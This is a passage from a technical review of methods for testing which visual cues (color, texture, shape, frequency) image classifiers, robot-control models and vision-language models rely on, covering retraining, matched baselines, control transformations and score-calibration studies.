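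They also identify a more specific leak, which arises because many attribution methods give negative scores to pixels that count against the network's answer. Suppose a network treats spots as strong evidence for "leopard" and therefore as evidence against "cheetah", although cheetahs have spots too. Deleting the highest-scoring pixels erases the spots from the leopard pictures but leaves them in the cheetah pictures. A network retrained on these pictures can then use spots as a nearly perfect clue that the animal is a cheetah.

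Cai and colleagues reproduced the finding that popular methods do worse than random under ROAR. When they instead kept the highest-scoring pixels and deleted the rest, integrated gradients consistently performed best in their small-scale tests, as they had expected on theoretical grounds. So even with retraining, how well a method performs can depend on whether one deletes or keeps the pixels it ranks highest.

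Their proposed remedy changes less of the original network than full retraining does. They freeze every layer except the last, which uses the network's internal features to choose a class, and retrain only that layer on the altered pictures. This is about 100 times faster than full retraining when they use a tenth of the training pictures and a tenth of the usual passes through them.

Retraining only the last layer could also be useful for testing transformations. If a new last layer restores accuracy on gray pictures, the original network's features still distinguish the classes without color, and the failure came from how the old last layer combined them. This method leaves less room for new strategies than training a whole model, because the network can't learn new features. But the new layer can still use features that the old one didn't, so restored accuracy doesn't show whether the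 original classifier relied on color or failed because gray pictures were unfamiliar.

Song, Cha and Seo (2026), in *On Pitfalls of RemOve-And-Retrain*, show that the accuracy of retrained networks also depends on the form of the deleted area. They deleted the same share of each picture either as scattered random pixels or as one randomly placed rectangle, then retrained on CUB-200, a collection of photographs of 200 bird species:

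| Share deleted | Scattered pixels | One rectangle |
|---|---|---|
| 10% | 75.6% | 65.9% |
| 30% | 72.7% | 43.8% |
| 50% | 71.0% | 28.2% |
| 70% | 67.7% | 17.1% |
| 90% | 62.0% | 5.3% |

Neither mask depends on any network, so the differences come from the pictures. Neighboring pixels resemble each other, so a few scattered ones can show roughly what the whole bird looks like, while a large rectangle may cover it entirely. The 13.15-point drop that persisted in the ImageNet experiment is therefore specific to deleting scattered pixels. Deleting 90% of the pixels in one block would probably have left a much larger drop.

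As a result, one can improve a ROAR score without learning anything about the network. Song and colleagues blurred the maps of pixel scores, which makes the deleted areas more compact. Blurring a map can't add information about the network, yet it improved the ROAR score by lowering retrained accuracy in 76 of 81 comparisons. Another simple smoothing operation did so in 74.

Suppose an image has two unrelated pixels, and its label is the value of the first. One attribution method correctly reports which pixel a model uses. If a model uses the second pixel, ROAR deletes that pixel and trains a new model on the altered images. The new model can still predict the label perfectly from the first pixel, so the method scores badly. Another method always reports the first pixel, and it gets the best possible score for every model without examining any of them. Song and colleagues do not want researchers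 to give up ROAR, but they warn against ranking methods by its score alone.

In tests of color, texture or shape, the part of the accuracy drop that persists after retraining depends on how a transformation damages images as well as how much it removes. Researchers should therefore compare two operations that remove the same property both before and after retraining. If shuffling squares leaves a large persistent drop and smooth warping leaves a small one, the large drop may be due more to cutting up the images than to the loss of shape.

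### Predicting race from filtered X-rays

*AI recognition of patient race in medical imaging* (Gichoya, Banerjee and colleagues, 2022) shows why it matters whether researchers train a new model on the transformed images. The researchers trained networks to predict patients' self-reported race from X-rays and other scans, a task radiologists widely believe to be almost impossible. They measured success by AUC, the probability that a network gives a higher score to a random picture from a group than to a random picture from outside it. Guessing gives an AUC of 0.5, and the networks scored between 0.91 and 0.99 on chest X-rays.

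The researchers then filtered the X-rays to find out which frequencies carry the information. *Reading Race* (Banerjee, Bhimireddy and colleagues, 2021), an earlier version of the study, states that they filtered the images used for both training and testing. The discussion in the 2022 version also refers to models trained on filtered images. Their summary describes the effect of filters "on model performance", which could be misread to mean that they tested an existing network on filtered images.

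With low-pass filtering, performance held up until the pictures were visibly very blurred. With high-pass filtering, it stayed high even when the radiologists among the researchers could no longer tell that the picture was an X-ray. Banerjee and colleagues also trained networks on single frequency bands and on pictures with one band missing. The band limits are diameters of circles in the frequency plot, with larger numbers for finer detail, and the AUCs are for recognizing White patients:

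| Band | AUC with only this band | AUC without this band |
|---|---|---|
| 10–25 | 0.86 | 0.90 |
| 50–75 | 0.87 | 0.91 |
| 100–125 | 0.84 | 0.91 |
| 125–150 | 0.75 | 0.91 |
| 10–150 | 0.91 | 0.82 |

The band from 50 to 75 is enough by itself for an AUC of 0.87, but deleting it makes hardly any difference because the information is highly redundant and a new network can find it outside the band.

The results support the claim that information about self-reported race is present throughout the frequency spectrum of the pictures and that standard networks can learn to extract it. They do not show which frequencies a network trained on ordinary X-rays uses, because the table would look the same even if that network depended almost entirely on fine grain. The researchers do not report how the original network performed on the filtered pictures, so we cannot calculate a recovered part.

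In a separate test, the researchers left the network unchanged and added noise or blur only to the test pictures. The AUC fell sharply. The exact figures are uncertain. For blurred pictures, the text of the 2021 version gives 0.64 to 0.72, while its supplementary table gives 0.59 to 0.64. The researchers did not match the strength of the blur to that of the low-pass filter, so the difference between these results and the strong results after low-pass filtering can't be attributed to unfamiliarity.

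Small differences in the table, such as 0.01, are unreliable because the networks started from weights learned on ImageNet photographs and every experiment used the same random seed. Gichoya and colleagues argue that measures of variation would be uninformative with such large collections and effects. That is reasonable for the gap between 0.91 and 0.75, but a large test set does not measure how much results would change if the networks were trained again.

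Banerjee and colleagues also took a network trained to detect disease, froze its features and fitted a new last layer to predict race, which gave AUCs between 0.80 and 0.86. The features therefore contain information about race, but the study doesn't prove that diagnostic networks use it, because the original last layer may have ignored it when making a diagnosis. To find out, one would have to test the diagnostic network itself.

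Gichoya and colleagues also ask whether developers could make medical networks "colorblind" by removing racial information from the images. Retraining is well suited to this question because the answer depends on whether a new network could still find the information after filtering, not on what any existing network uses. In these experiments, new networks usually could still find it.

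## Comparing with models that met the transformation in training

An augmentation-matched baseline is a comparison network trained on both original and transformed pictures, so that both kinds are familiar to it. If the transformation removes color, the baseline can show what a network does when color is available, whereas a network trained only on gray pictures never has any color to use. The experimenter tests the baseline and an ordinary network on both kinds of picture and compares how much accuracy each one loses.

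The two networks should have the same architecture, number of training steps and augmentation, except that one also trains on transformed pictures. A simple way to do this is to transform a random half of its pictures on each pass through the data. The choice of pictures must not depend on their class, because if most of the gray pictures showed cats, the network could learn to answer "cat" whenever a picture is gray. As with retraining, the experimenter needs several networks of each kind to see how much the drop in accuracy varies by chance.

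The two networks should also be about equally accurate on the original pictures, because a network that starts with lower accuracy has less to lose. Extra augmentation often lowers this accuracy. If a gap remains, one can compare many networks at once, as *In Search of Forgotten Domain Generalization* (Mayilvahanan, Zimmermann and colleagues, 2024) does by plotting accuracy on unusual pictures against accuracy on ordinary ones. Networks with the same kind of training fall roughly along a line. A network's height above the line for ordinary training, called its effective robustness, measures how much more accurate it is on unusual pictures than its ordinary accuracy would predict.

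### Training on the transformation itself or on a similar one

Training the baseline on the transformation used in the test makes the test images familiar, but it can also change which cues the network uses. For example, a network that depends on color misclassifies many of its gray training images, so training shifts it toward other cues.

The alternative is to train on an alteration that resembles the test transformation but leaves the target property intact. If the test shuffles patches, for example, the training images could be unshuffled pictures with the same seams added. The network then learns to classify images with seams, while shape remains as useful for classification as before.

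The invented task shows the difference. Model A follows color, while model B follows shape but answers "positive" whenever n, the side effect of grayscale conversion, is 1. Suppose we train each model again with altered images in half of its training set, and that A's training still favors color and B's still favors shape:

| Added to training | A, ordinary | A, grayscale | B, ordinary | B, grayscale |
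|---|---|---|---|---|
| Nothing | 95% | 50% | 90% | 50% |
| Grayscale images | 95% | 90% | 90% | 90% |
| Images with n changed and color kept | 95% | 50% | 90% | 90% |

When training includes grayscale images, A learns to use shape when color is missing, and B loses its quirk because the quirk now causes errors. The accuracy drop nearly disappears for both. Yet A still classifies every color image by color, and reversing the colors would still cut its accuracy to 5%. Training with only n changed separates the two models, because it also removes B's quirk but leaves A failing on grayscale images, which A has not learned to classify without color.

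If a network's accuracy still drops on transformed images after it has been trained with the same transformation, the drop is fairly easy to interpret. The images are familiar to this augmented network, so it must be using the target property or something else that the transformation destroys. If its drop is smaller than the ordinary network's, the difference is ambiguous, because the augmented network may have learned new cues as well as getting used to the images.

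A model can be trained on images altered to copy the transformation's side effects while keeping the target property. If this training removes the accuracy drop on transformed images, the copied side effects probably caused it. If the drop persists, the cause may be the missing property or a side effect that the experimenter did not think to copy. Some side effects, such as seams, are easy to copy, but the look of a gray picture is hard to imitate without removing color.

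### A matched pair for grayscale

In *The Shape of Events*, Kihara, Yasuki and Taki (2026) trained a pair of networks that comes close to this design, although their subject was event cameras, sensors that record only changes in brightness. They used distillation, in which a student network learns to imitate the outputs of a teacher network.

Three of their students are useful here. All three were ResNet-34s, smaller relatives of ResNet-50, and also learned the correct labels from color photographs. Their teachers had trained on different kinds of picture. For the student with the grayscale teacher, the imitation part of training used gray pictures, so this student learned from color and gray together. These are their accuracies on ImageNet:

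| Teacher trained on | Student in color | Student in grayscale | Drop |
|---|---|---|---|
| Color photographs | 74.72% | 62.97% | 11.75 points |
| Grayscale photographs | 74.60% | 69.51% | 5.09 points |
| Event-camera recordings | 69.70% | 64.64% | 5.06 points |

The first two students are almost equally accurate on color pictures, which makes their drops easy to compare. Training with gray pictures reduced the drop from 11.75 points to 5.09. The remaining drop is evidence that the second student still uses color when it is available, or uses edges that disappear in gray.

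The 6.66 points could reflect familiarity with gray pictures or weaker reliance on color. Kihara and colleagues also rotated the hues of the test pictures, which leaves them colorful but makes the colors wrong. The student with the grayscale teacher again lost less accuracy than an ordinary network. Training on gray pictures would not make a blue strawberry familiar, so this result is some evidence that the student relies less on color.

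The student with the event-camera teacher trained only on color pictures, but its teacher had no color input, so imitating the teacher rewarded the student for using other cues. Its accuracy fell only 5.06 points in grayscale, which suggests that part of an ordinary network's drop comes from relying on color. This comparison is harder to interpret, though, because the student was about five points less accurate to begin with. It also handled sketches better than an ordinary network, so it may tolerate unfamiliar pictures better in general. All three students used the same random seed, so the variation between training runs is unknown.

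### A robot that fails in grayscale

Training a model on transformed images can also remove the reliance that an experimenter wants to measure. Watanabe, Sato and Yoshioka (2026) give a clear example from robot control in *Lights, Camera, Malfunction*. They tested vision-language-action models, which take camera images and a written instruction and produce a robot's movements. They measured the share of tasks completed rather than accuracy, but interpreting a drop poses the same problem as it does for a classifier.

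They first ran experiments in a simulator, using three sets of tasks from LIBERO, a standard benchmark. They trained one version of a small model, SmolVLA, without augmentation as a baseline, and another with broad color changes: random hue shifts of up to 180 degrees in either direction, saturation between 0 and 4 times normal, brightness between 0.2 and 3 times normal, and mild changes in contrast and sharpness.

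The researchers then tested both models on grayscale pictures and under a simulated spotlight. They either picked the light's color, intensity, height and beam width at random for each attempt or searched for the settings that did the most harm.

| Tasks | Model | Ordinary | Grayscale | Random light | Worst light |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| LIBERO-Spatial | Baseline | 81.2% | 0.0% | 15.4% | 0.0% |
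| | Broad color changes | 79.4% | 80.1% | 77.4% | 78.8% |
| LIBERO-Object | Baseline | 89.4% | 10.0% | 7.8% | 0.0% |
| | Broad color changes | 89.8% | 90.5% | 91.6% | 93.2% |
| LIBERO-10 | Baseline | 58.4% | 0.0% | 22.4% | 0.0% |
| | Broad color changes | 50.2% | 47.8% | 49.2% | 47.2% |

The baseline's collapse in grayscale may be due to the color features it had learned, as Watanabe and colleagues conclude, but the collapse alone doesn't establish this. The baseline had trained without any color or lighting augmentation, and it also did very badly under random spotlights, when the scene still had colors. On LIBERO-Object, the spotlights lowered its performance slightly more than removing color did. A model this sensitive to lighting might fail on grayscale images whether or not it uses color.

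The spotlight is an imperfect control because it changes the apparent colors of objects along with their brightness and shading. A model that looks for a red object could fail because of the color change. White light of varying strength would have been a better control, but the researchers do not report results for it separately.

Success rates in robot control also exaggerate small problems, because one bad movement can make a whole task fail. In a task with five movements, a robot completes 82% of its attempts if each movement succeeds 96% of the time, but only 3% if each succeeds half the time. A score of zero therefore does not mean that the model got no useful information from the gray images.

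The model trained with broad color changes did as well in grayscale as in color, so it does not need color, and the gray pictures contain enough information for these tasks. Missing information therefore cannot explain the baseline's 0.0%. The baseline may have failed because it relied on color, because gray pictures were unfamiliar, or both. The augmented model's success does not separate these explanations, because its training addressed both. Random hue shifts made color a poor guide, so training favored relying on it less, and saturation could fall to zero, so nearly gray pictures were already familiar.

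### Telling red from blue

Watanabe and colleagues next trained new models for a real robot arm. One task was to pick up either a red or a blue ball, as instructed, when the balls differed only in color. The models started from a pretrained SmolVLA and learned from 240 demonstrations in which a person steered the arm. The researchers trained a baseline, a model with broad color changes, and a third model with a method they call ChromaGuard. ChromaGuard varies saturation, brightness, contrast and sharpness over the same ranges as the broad color changes but never changes hue.

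Each model made 80 attempts in ordinary light and 80 under a colored spotlight. The researchers give the share of failures in which the robot took the wrong ball, from which one can work out the counts:

| Model | Success, ordinary light | Wrong ball | Success, colored light | Wrong ball |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Baseline | 78.8% | 2 of 17 failures | 21.3% | 14 of 63 failures |
| Broad color changes | 48.8% | 37 of 41 failures | 37.5% | 40 of 50 failures |
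| Changes that spare hue | 95.0% | 0 of 4 failures | 88.8% | 2 of 9 failures |

In ordinary light, the model trained with broad color changes did about as well as chance, taking the right ball 39 times and the wrong one 37 times. The baseline took the right ball 63 times and the wrong one twice. Both models had the same architecture and demonstrations, so the augmentation evidently stopped the model from using color, which makes sense because the random hue shifts could pair the instruction to pick up the red ball with a ball of any hue.

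The model trained with broad color changes would therefore be a misleading baseline for a grayscale test on this task. It already chooses at random, so it would probably lose little accuracy in grayscale. Anyone who took that small drop as the effect of missing color would attribute the ordinary model's whole drop to unfamiliar pictures, even though the ordinary model uses color to choose the ball.

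In 49 of its 63 failures under colored light, the baseline did not take the wrong ball. In another task, with a single red ball and no choice to make, colored light cut the baseline's success rate from 67.5% to zero in 40 attempts. Most of the drop in success therefore came from something other than confusing the two colors. The robot may still have used redness to locate the ball, so these failures don't prove that unfamiliar input alone caused the drop.

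Watanabe and colleagues report grayscale results only in simulation, and only for the baseline and the model trained with broad color changes. The most useful missing number is the grayscale score of the hue-sparing model. That model clearly uses color to choose between the balls, and its training included nearly gray pictures. Its saturation settings were spread evenly between 0 and 4, so about one in 20 left a picture with less than a fifth of its normal saturation.

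If missing color were the model's only problem in grayscale, the robot should still grasp a ball but choose between them at random. It would succeed about 48% of the time, and in nearly all its failures it would pick up the wrong ball. If gray pictures disrupted the model more generally, the robot would often fail to pick up either ball. The balls would need equal brightness in the gray version, because pure red normally converts to a lighter gray than pure blue, and the model could use that difference to tell them apart.

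Existing models allow an even better comparison. Watanabe and colleagues trained a variant whose augmentation left both hue and saturation unchanged, and so never produced faded colors. This variant succeeded in 92.5% of 40 attempts in ordinary light and never took the wrong ball. Both models use color, but only the other one was trained on nearly gray images, so a difference between their grayscale scores would mostly reflect familiarity with such images.

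The augmentation that preserves hue still changes saturation and brightness, which are the main differences between red and pink. Even so, the model trained with it did best on a task with red and pink objects, succeeding in 82.5% of its attempts, compared with 65.0% for the baseline and 50.0% for the model trained with broad color changes. Each model made only 40 attempts.

The result also depends on the starting model. The researchers repeated the red and blue task with a different pretrained model, π0.5, and got 47.5% for the baseline, 40.0% with broad color changes and 51.3% with hue spared. In all three cases, most failures involved the wrong ball. This model hardly used color to choose a ball even without augmentation, so the hue-sparing method had little reliance on color to preserve.

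### Training recipes

Most published comparisons use models whose developers chose the augmentation to raise accuracy, not to support later tests. These models differ in which transformed images are familiar from training, and often also in which cues they use.

Hermann, Chen and Kornblith (2019), in *The Origins and Prevalence of Texture Bias in Convolutional Neural Networks*, measured the second effect. They trained ResNet-50 networks on ImageNet, changing one thing at a time, and tested them on cue-conflict images. Shape bias is the share of answers that match the shape, out of all answers that match either the shape or the texture.

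| Change to training | Shape bias | ImageNet accuracy |
|---|---|---|
| None (random crops) | 19.5% | 76.6% |
| Cutout (blanking out a square) | 21.4% | 76.9% |
| Gaussian blur | 25.2% | 75.8% |
| Color distortion | 25.8% | 76.9% |
| Gaussian noise | 30.7% | 75.6% |
| Center crops in place of random ones | 28.4% | 70.7% |

Color distortion hardly changed accuracy but raised shape bias by six points, so two networks with the same accuracy can still use different cues. The effects were also cumulative. Shape bias reached 62.2% and accuracy fell to 71.1% when training combined color distortion, blur, noise, larger crops, more frequent augmentation and a longer schedule.

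These shifts involve more than better performance on cue-conflict images, so familiarity with noisy or blurred pictures would not by itself explain them. With noise in training, the share of all answers that matched the shape rose from 11.7% to 17.2%, and the share that matched the texture fell from 48.4% to 38.8%.

Hermann and colleagues also give an early example of an augmentation-matched baseline. SimCLR is a method that learns without labels by giving similar features to two altered copies of the same picture. A network trained this way had a shape bias of 37.0%, compared with 21.9% for one trained with labels in the usual way. When the researchers trained a network with labels and SimCLR's augmentation, its shape bias was 40.4%. They concluded that augmentation mattered more than the training objective.

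Burgert and colleagues did not compare their two ResNet-50s with models trained on patch-shuffled images. Under a six-by-six patch shuffle, the model with basic training retained 28% of its accuracy and the one with a modern training recipe retained 62%. The researchers list stronger regularization, better augmentation and longer training as likely reasons for the difference, but the two recipes differ in all of these at once. They also warn that Cutout resembles patch shuffle, since both put hard-edged squares in the picture.

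Adding only Cutout to the basic recipe would be a good test, because Cutout makes square edges familiar but seems to change the choice between shape and texture very little. In the results above, it raised shape bias by two points. If adding Cutout raised retained accuracy well above 28%, familiarity with squares would be the likely reason.

Pretraining has similar effects. Burgert and colleagues tested ResNet-50s, some pretrained on ImageNet and others trained from scratch, on five collections of everyday pictures. The networks trained from scratch lost more accuracy when the researchers removed color or texture, but in several cases they lost less under strong shuffling, most clearly on a collection of flower photographs. The researchers suggest that these networks rely on texture or color when shape is badly damaged. But the two networks were far from matched on flowers. The one trained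 from scratch was right on only 52% of the original pictures, compared with 92% for the pretrained one, and the flowers it classified correctly may have been the ones with the most distinctive colors and textures.

A weak baseline can also make a new training method look better than it is. Kihara and colleagues repeated their main comparison using a stronger training recipe, with longer training and blended pictures. The event-camera student's lead over the ordinary network shrank from 3.6 to 1.8 points on hue-rotated pictures and from 4.4 to 2.0 points on sketches. Its advantage against small adversarial changes disappeared because the ordinary network became much more resistant. Anyone who compares a new model with an old baseline should therefore retrain the baseline with the new model's recipe.

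### Black squares that look like a crossword puzzle

Unfamiliar pictures can push a network toward particular wrong answers. In *Missingness Bias in Model Debugging*, Jain, Salman and colleagues (2022) covered parts of ImageNet photographs with black 16-by-16-pixel squares, and a ResNet-50's answers shifted toward a few classes such as maze, crossword puzzle and carton. The researchers call this missingness bias, because the network responds to the squares that mark the missing parts as well as to what remains of the picture.

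The bias appeared even when they covered the least important parts first, so the network's changed answers did not depend on the object being hidden. Once they had covered a quarter of the picture, most of the ResNet's new answers had little to do with its original answer. For example, it classified a photograph of a flatworm as a crossword puzzle, a jigsaw puzzle or a cliff dwelling, depending on which squares were black.

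This also undermines LIME, a common method for explaining a network's answers by covering parts of a picture to find out which ones matter. Jain and colleagues checked LIME's explanations by covering the parts it ranked highest. For the ResNet, this changed the answers about as fast as covering parts chosen at random, because the black squares had a large effect almost regardless of where they were.

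The researchers then trained new networks with a random 50% of the squares covered. The new ResNets changed their predictions much less often. Random covering doesn't remove any particular property, so this training is unlikely to make a network stop using color or texture in general. It may still lead the network to use more parts of the object, so the improvement may not come only from familiarity with covered images.

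Vision transformers behaved differently, because the researchers could delete the covered patches from the input without putting anything in their place. These networks mostly kept their answers, and training with missing patches changed little. The comparison with the ResNet therefore combines a difference in architecture with a difference in how the researchers removed the squares. (Some later methods correct missingness bias without new training.)

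Counting the wrong answers by class is an easy way to check for the same problem in other tests. ImageNet has a class for jigsaw puzzles, and a shuffled photograph looks a little like one. Under the 0.5 probability threshold that Burgert and colleagues used, a network that gave most of its probability to "jigsaw puzzle" would be marked wrong even if "dog" ranked first among the 16 everyday categories. Many such answers would suggest that the seams caused those errors, rather than a need for shape.

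### Drawings in the pretraining data

It is often unclear which kinds of picture are familiar to a model trained on a huge collection from the web. Mayilvahanan and colleagues examined this for CLIP models, which learn to match pictures with captions. These models had done far better than networks trained on ImageNet at classifying sketches, paintings and clip art, and many researchers took this as a sign that CLIP could handle kinds of picture absent from its training.

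To check what was in the training data, the researchers labeled thousands of pictures by hand and trained classifiers to separate photographs from renditions, such as drawings and paintings. They then applied the classifiers to a web collection of 200 million pictures. At least 7.9% of these, or about 16 million, were renditions, and a less strict estimate is 13.9%. For ImageNet, the figures are 0.4% and 1.2%.

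They then trained CLIP models from scratch on three sets of about 57 million pictures each. These are the accuracies on test sets from which the researchers had removed pictures of the wrong kind:

| Training pictures | Photographs | Renditions |
|---|---|---|
| Photographs only | 39.7% | 17.8% |
| Photographs, with 13 million replaced by renditions | 39.0% | 40.8% |
| Random sample of the web collection | 37.0% | 39.6% |

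The first two models are well matched because they have the same architecture, the same amount of training data and almost the same accuracy on photographs. The model trained without renditions is less than half as accurate on renditions as the other. The researchers found a similar gap at every training set size they tried, from 4 million to 57 million pictures, so more photographs do not seem to make up for the lack of renditions.

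The photographs-only model may fail on drawings because they look unfamiliar, because it relies on texture, or for both reasons, so the 23-point gap should not be attributed entirely to familiarity. The researchers sorted pictures largely by texture and counted those with flat or simplified textures as renditions. Training on 13 million renditions makes drawings familiar, but it also penalizes a network that depends on fine texture.

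The result changes how to interpret the high scores of current models on silhouettes, sketches and stylized pictures. A web-trained model that does well on paintings has probably seen millions of pictures in related styles. Its small drop in accuracy can't be compared directly with the large drop of an ImageNet network, because the test images are much more familiar to the web-trained model.

Removing near copies of the test pictures from the training data does not solve this, because other pictures in the same style can remain. In earlier work, researchers deleted training pictures that closely resembled those in several standard tests, and the resulting models still did well. Mayilvahanan and colleagues found that at least 6.4% of the remaining pictures, about 11 million, were renditions.

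Training on related styles can also improve accuracy on transformed images. *When and How Does CLIP Enable Domain and Compositional Generalization?* (2025) reports that when sketches were the unseen test style, adding clip art and paintings to the training data helped a lot. Adding infographics and quick doodles helped little or slightly lowered accuracy, although a doodle might seem closer to a sketch than a painting is. An experimenter therefore can't tell by looking which training pictures will make a transformation familiar, and may have to train with and without them to find out.

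## When the model cannot be retrained

Retraining a very large model costs too much for most people who want to test it, and it is impossible for anyone who can only send images to the model through an interface. The other options depend on how much access the experimenter has. An experimenter who sees only the model's answers can still compare the transformation with a control. If the interface also returns the scores behind those answers, the experimenter can fit a small correction to them. An experimenter who has the weights can update or refit small parts of the network.

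### Control transformations

A control transformation should make images about as unfamiliar to the model as the test transformation does, but preserve the target property.

For grayscale, one control is a uniform tint, which multiplies the red, green and blue channels by fixed factors such as 1, 0.85 and 0.6. The picture takes on an orange cast, but a strawberry is still redder than its leaves. A tint may be too mild, since many training photographs were taken in warm light. Rotating every hue by the same angle makes the picture look stranger and keeps most of the edges between colors. But a model that relies on red to recognize strawberries will fail on blue ones, so recoloring is only a control for lost color contrast.

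The control for frequency filtering is to remove the same amount of energy from another band. The control for patch shuffling is to draw the patch seams on an unshuffled image, as Burgert and colleagues did.

The result is a difference of drops:

D = (A_orig − A_trans) − (A_orig − A_ctrl) = A_ctrl − A_trans.

A_ctrl is the accuracy on control pictures. The original accuracy cancels out, so D is A_ctrl minus the accuracy on transformed pictures.

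Suppose the drop under the test transformation is R + I + U_trans, where R comes from the missing target property, I from other lost information and U_trans from unfamiliarity. If the control removes no information, its drop is U_ctrl alone, and

D = R + I + (U_trans − U_ctrl).

D therefore equals R only if the transformation destroys nothing else and both operations are equally unfamiliar to the model. The formula also assumes that the losses add up, which fails when the control alone greatly lowers accuracy. In the invented task, changing n alone is a perfect control, and D is correctly 45 points for model A and zero for model B. But the model that follows color and also has B's quirk is right 50% of the time under both operations. Its D is zero although it depends on color completely, because the control reduces it to guessing. Weaker settings of both operations may then give a clearer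 result.

The seam control shows how much D can change a comparison between models. For the eight-by-eight shuffle, D in retained accuracy is 47 points for the basic ResNet-50, 21 for the modern one and 56 for ConvNeXtV2. The basic ResNet-50 lost the most under the shuffle itself, but ConvNeXtV2 has the largest D. With the seams in place, the basic ResNet-50 had only 54 points left to lose, so its D could not exceed 54.

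Both operations should use the same pictures because this makes D more precise, which matters when every query costs money. If 150 of 1,000 pictures are classified correctly only under the control and 50 only under the transformation, D is 10 points with a standard error of about 1.4 points.

### Published comparisons

Hernández-Cámara, Gomez-Villa and colleagues (2025), in *Contrast Sensitivity in Multimodal Large Language Models*, used the equal-energy control on models that take images and text and answer in text. They first showed each model faint noise patterns at different spatial frequencies and asked, in 25 wordings, whether it could see a pattern. They then weakened one frequency band at a time in ordinary photographs, removing the same amount of variance each time. Two InternVL3 models lost the most accuracy when the weakened bands were the ones where they had been best at detecting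 faint patterns.

The researchers assume that an equal loss of variance means an equal pixel error, but this holds only if the filter removes each band completely. If a band holds a share E of the picture's variance and the filter multiplies its waves by a factor a, the picture loses (1 − a²)E of its variance, while the mean squared change is (1 − a)²E. Erasing a band with E = 4% makes both quantities 4%. Removing 4% of the variance from a band with E = 40% requires a factor of about 0.95, which makes the squared change only about 0.1%. Raising the squared change to 4% would require a factor of 0.68. Fixing the squared change directly is safer.

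Matching the pixel error of two transformations does not guarantee that they are equally unfamiliar to the model. Hernández-Cámara and colleagues either weakened a frequency band or added noise to it, calibrating the two changes to produce the same pixel error, and the models lost more accuracy with the noise. Another filter is therefore a better control for filtering than noise is.

*Interpreting Adversarially Trained Convolutional Neural Networks* (2019) includes an early comparison of low-pass filtering with random filtering. On images it had originally classified correctly, a standard network was 15.8% accurate after low-pass filtering and 73.5% accurate after random filtering. For a network trained to resist adversarial attacks, the figures were 71.1% and 73.4%. Since the two networks were about equally accurate on randomly filtered images, a general weakness on filtered images probably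 doesn't explain the 55-point gap on low-pass ones, though a specific weakness on smooth images might still explain it.

A difference of drops can also compare two parts of a picture. Moayeri, Pope and colleagues (2022), in *A Comprehensive Study of Image Classification Model Sensitivity*, added random noise either to the object or to the background in about 5,000 test pictures, at seven strengths. If a_fg is the accuracy with noise on the object, a_bg the accuracy with noise on the background and ā their average, their relative foreground sensitivity is

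RFS = (a_bg − a_fg) / (2 · min(ā, 1 − ā)).

The denominator is the largest gap possible at that average accuracy, so RFS runs from −1 to 1. Most models were more sensitive to noise on the object than on the background, but the background often mattered more for ships and birds. Among ResNets, adversarial training lowered RFS, which Moayeri and colleagues interpret as greater use of the background.

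The scaling can exaggerate small gaps near perfect accuracy. A model that scores 100% with background noise and 90% with object noise gets an RFS of 1, while one that scores 55% and 45% gets 0.1, although both gaps are ten points. Noise of equal strength per pixel also disturbs a large background more than a small object, but the researchers got similar results when they equalized the total amount of noise.

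### X-rays in false color

A model that answers in text usually samples its answers, so it may give different answers to the same question. *Mutual Colormap Dependence* (Vohra, Jiang and Xu, November 2026) separated this random variation from the effect of recoloring, using biomedical images that record only intensity. A colormap assigns a color to each intensity, so the same X-ray can appear in gray, in purple and yellow, or in blue and green.

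The researchers gave four vision-language models 64 chest X-rays, 50 questions about 16 other medical images, and 200 microscope pictures in which to count cell nuclei. They used a gray colormap and five colored ones, all of which get lighter as intensity rises. In every prompt, they instructed the model to ignore the colors.

They asked each question once under each of the six maps, and also six times about the gray picture. For both sets of six answers, they computed the entropy, which is 0 when all six agree, 0.451 for a split of five to one, and 0.693 for three to three. If recoloring has no effect, the two sets should disagree equally often on average. These are the results for the chest X-rays, where accuracy means agreement with the dataset's labels:

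| Model | Entropy, six colormaps | Entropy, six gray repeats | Accuracy in gray | Accuracy in colored maps |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Sonnet 4.6 | 0.257 | 0.046 | 56% | 49–58% |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 0.299 | 0.227 | 58% | 54–59% |
| GPT-5.4 | 0.151 | 0.045 | 69% | 64–68% |
| Qwen3-VL-235B | 0.431 | 0.386 | 54% | 32–41% |

Most of Qwen's disagreement also appears when the same gray image is repeated, so without that baseline Qwen would look the most sensitive to color. The baseline mattered even more for counting nuclei, where GPT-5.4's counts had an entropy of 1.613 across colormaps and 1.606 across gray repeats, both close to the maximum of 1.792.

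For the chest X-rays, the researchers also collected three answers under every map. This let them estimate how much of the variation the colormap explains:

MCD = H(p̄) − (1/K) Σₖ H(pₖ).

Here pₖ is the distribution of answers under map k, p̄ is the average of these distributions over the K maps, and H is entropy. The MCD is 0.693 for a model that always answers yes under three maps and always answers no under the other three, and zero for a model that answers at random under every map. Small samples inflate the estimate, so Vohra and colleagues shuffled the colormap labels to find the value expected by chance. All four models exceeded that value, Claude by 0.146 and the others by 0.019 to 0.040.

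For 29 of the 64 X-rays, at least one colored map reversed Claude's majority answer, compared with about four expected from random variation. Claude's accuracy in color stayed near its accuracy in gray because gains on some X-rays offset losses on others. An experimenter testing for reliance should therefore count changed answers as well as errors, since accuracy misses changes that cancel out.

Qwen was 17 points less accurate on average under the colored maps. The X-rays had no color to lose, so missing color can't explain the drop, which is an example of how much a control can lower a model's accuracy. Most of the loss came from refusals. In 83 of the 91 cases where a colored map changed Qwen's majority answer, the new majority answer was a refusal. A test that counts refusals as errors should also report them separately.

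The researchers left out each map in turn to check whether the disagreement came mainly from gray. Removing gray reduced disagreement detectably more than removing a colored map in only two of the 12 combinations of model and picture set. The models evidently gave different answers to different colored versions too. X-rays are normally gray, however, so this doesn't show how the models would treat a gray version of a color photograph.

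The study does not establish what the models reacted to, since the maps also differ in brightness and local contrast. Vohra and colleagues suggest using palettes with matched brightness to isolate hue. They also suggest testing harmless changes, such as a one-pixel shift or a slight resize, to measure how easily any change alters an answer.

### Correcting the output scores

Some interfaces return the score the model gives each class before it picks an answer. Sridhar, Xue and Wong (2026), in *Missingness Bias Calibration in Feature Attribution Explanations*, use these scores to correct missingness bias, the shift toward certain classes when parts of the input are blanked out. They measure the bias by comparing how often the model gives each answer on blanked inputs (q_c for class c) and on intact ones (p_c):

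Bias = Σ_c q_c · ln(q_c / p_c).

If a model calls half of the intact scans healthy but 90% of the blanked ones, the bias is 0.9 · ln(1.8) + 0.1 · ln(0.2), or about 0.37. Calculating the bias requires only the model's answers, so the check is easy to run for any transformation. A bias of zero doesn't mean that the answers are right, because a model that mistook every cat for a dog and every dog for a cat would score zero on a balanced test set.

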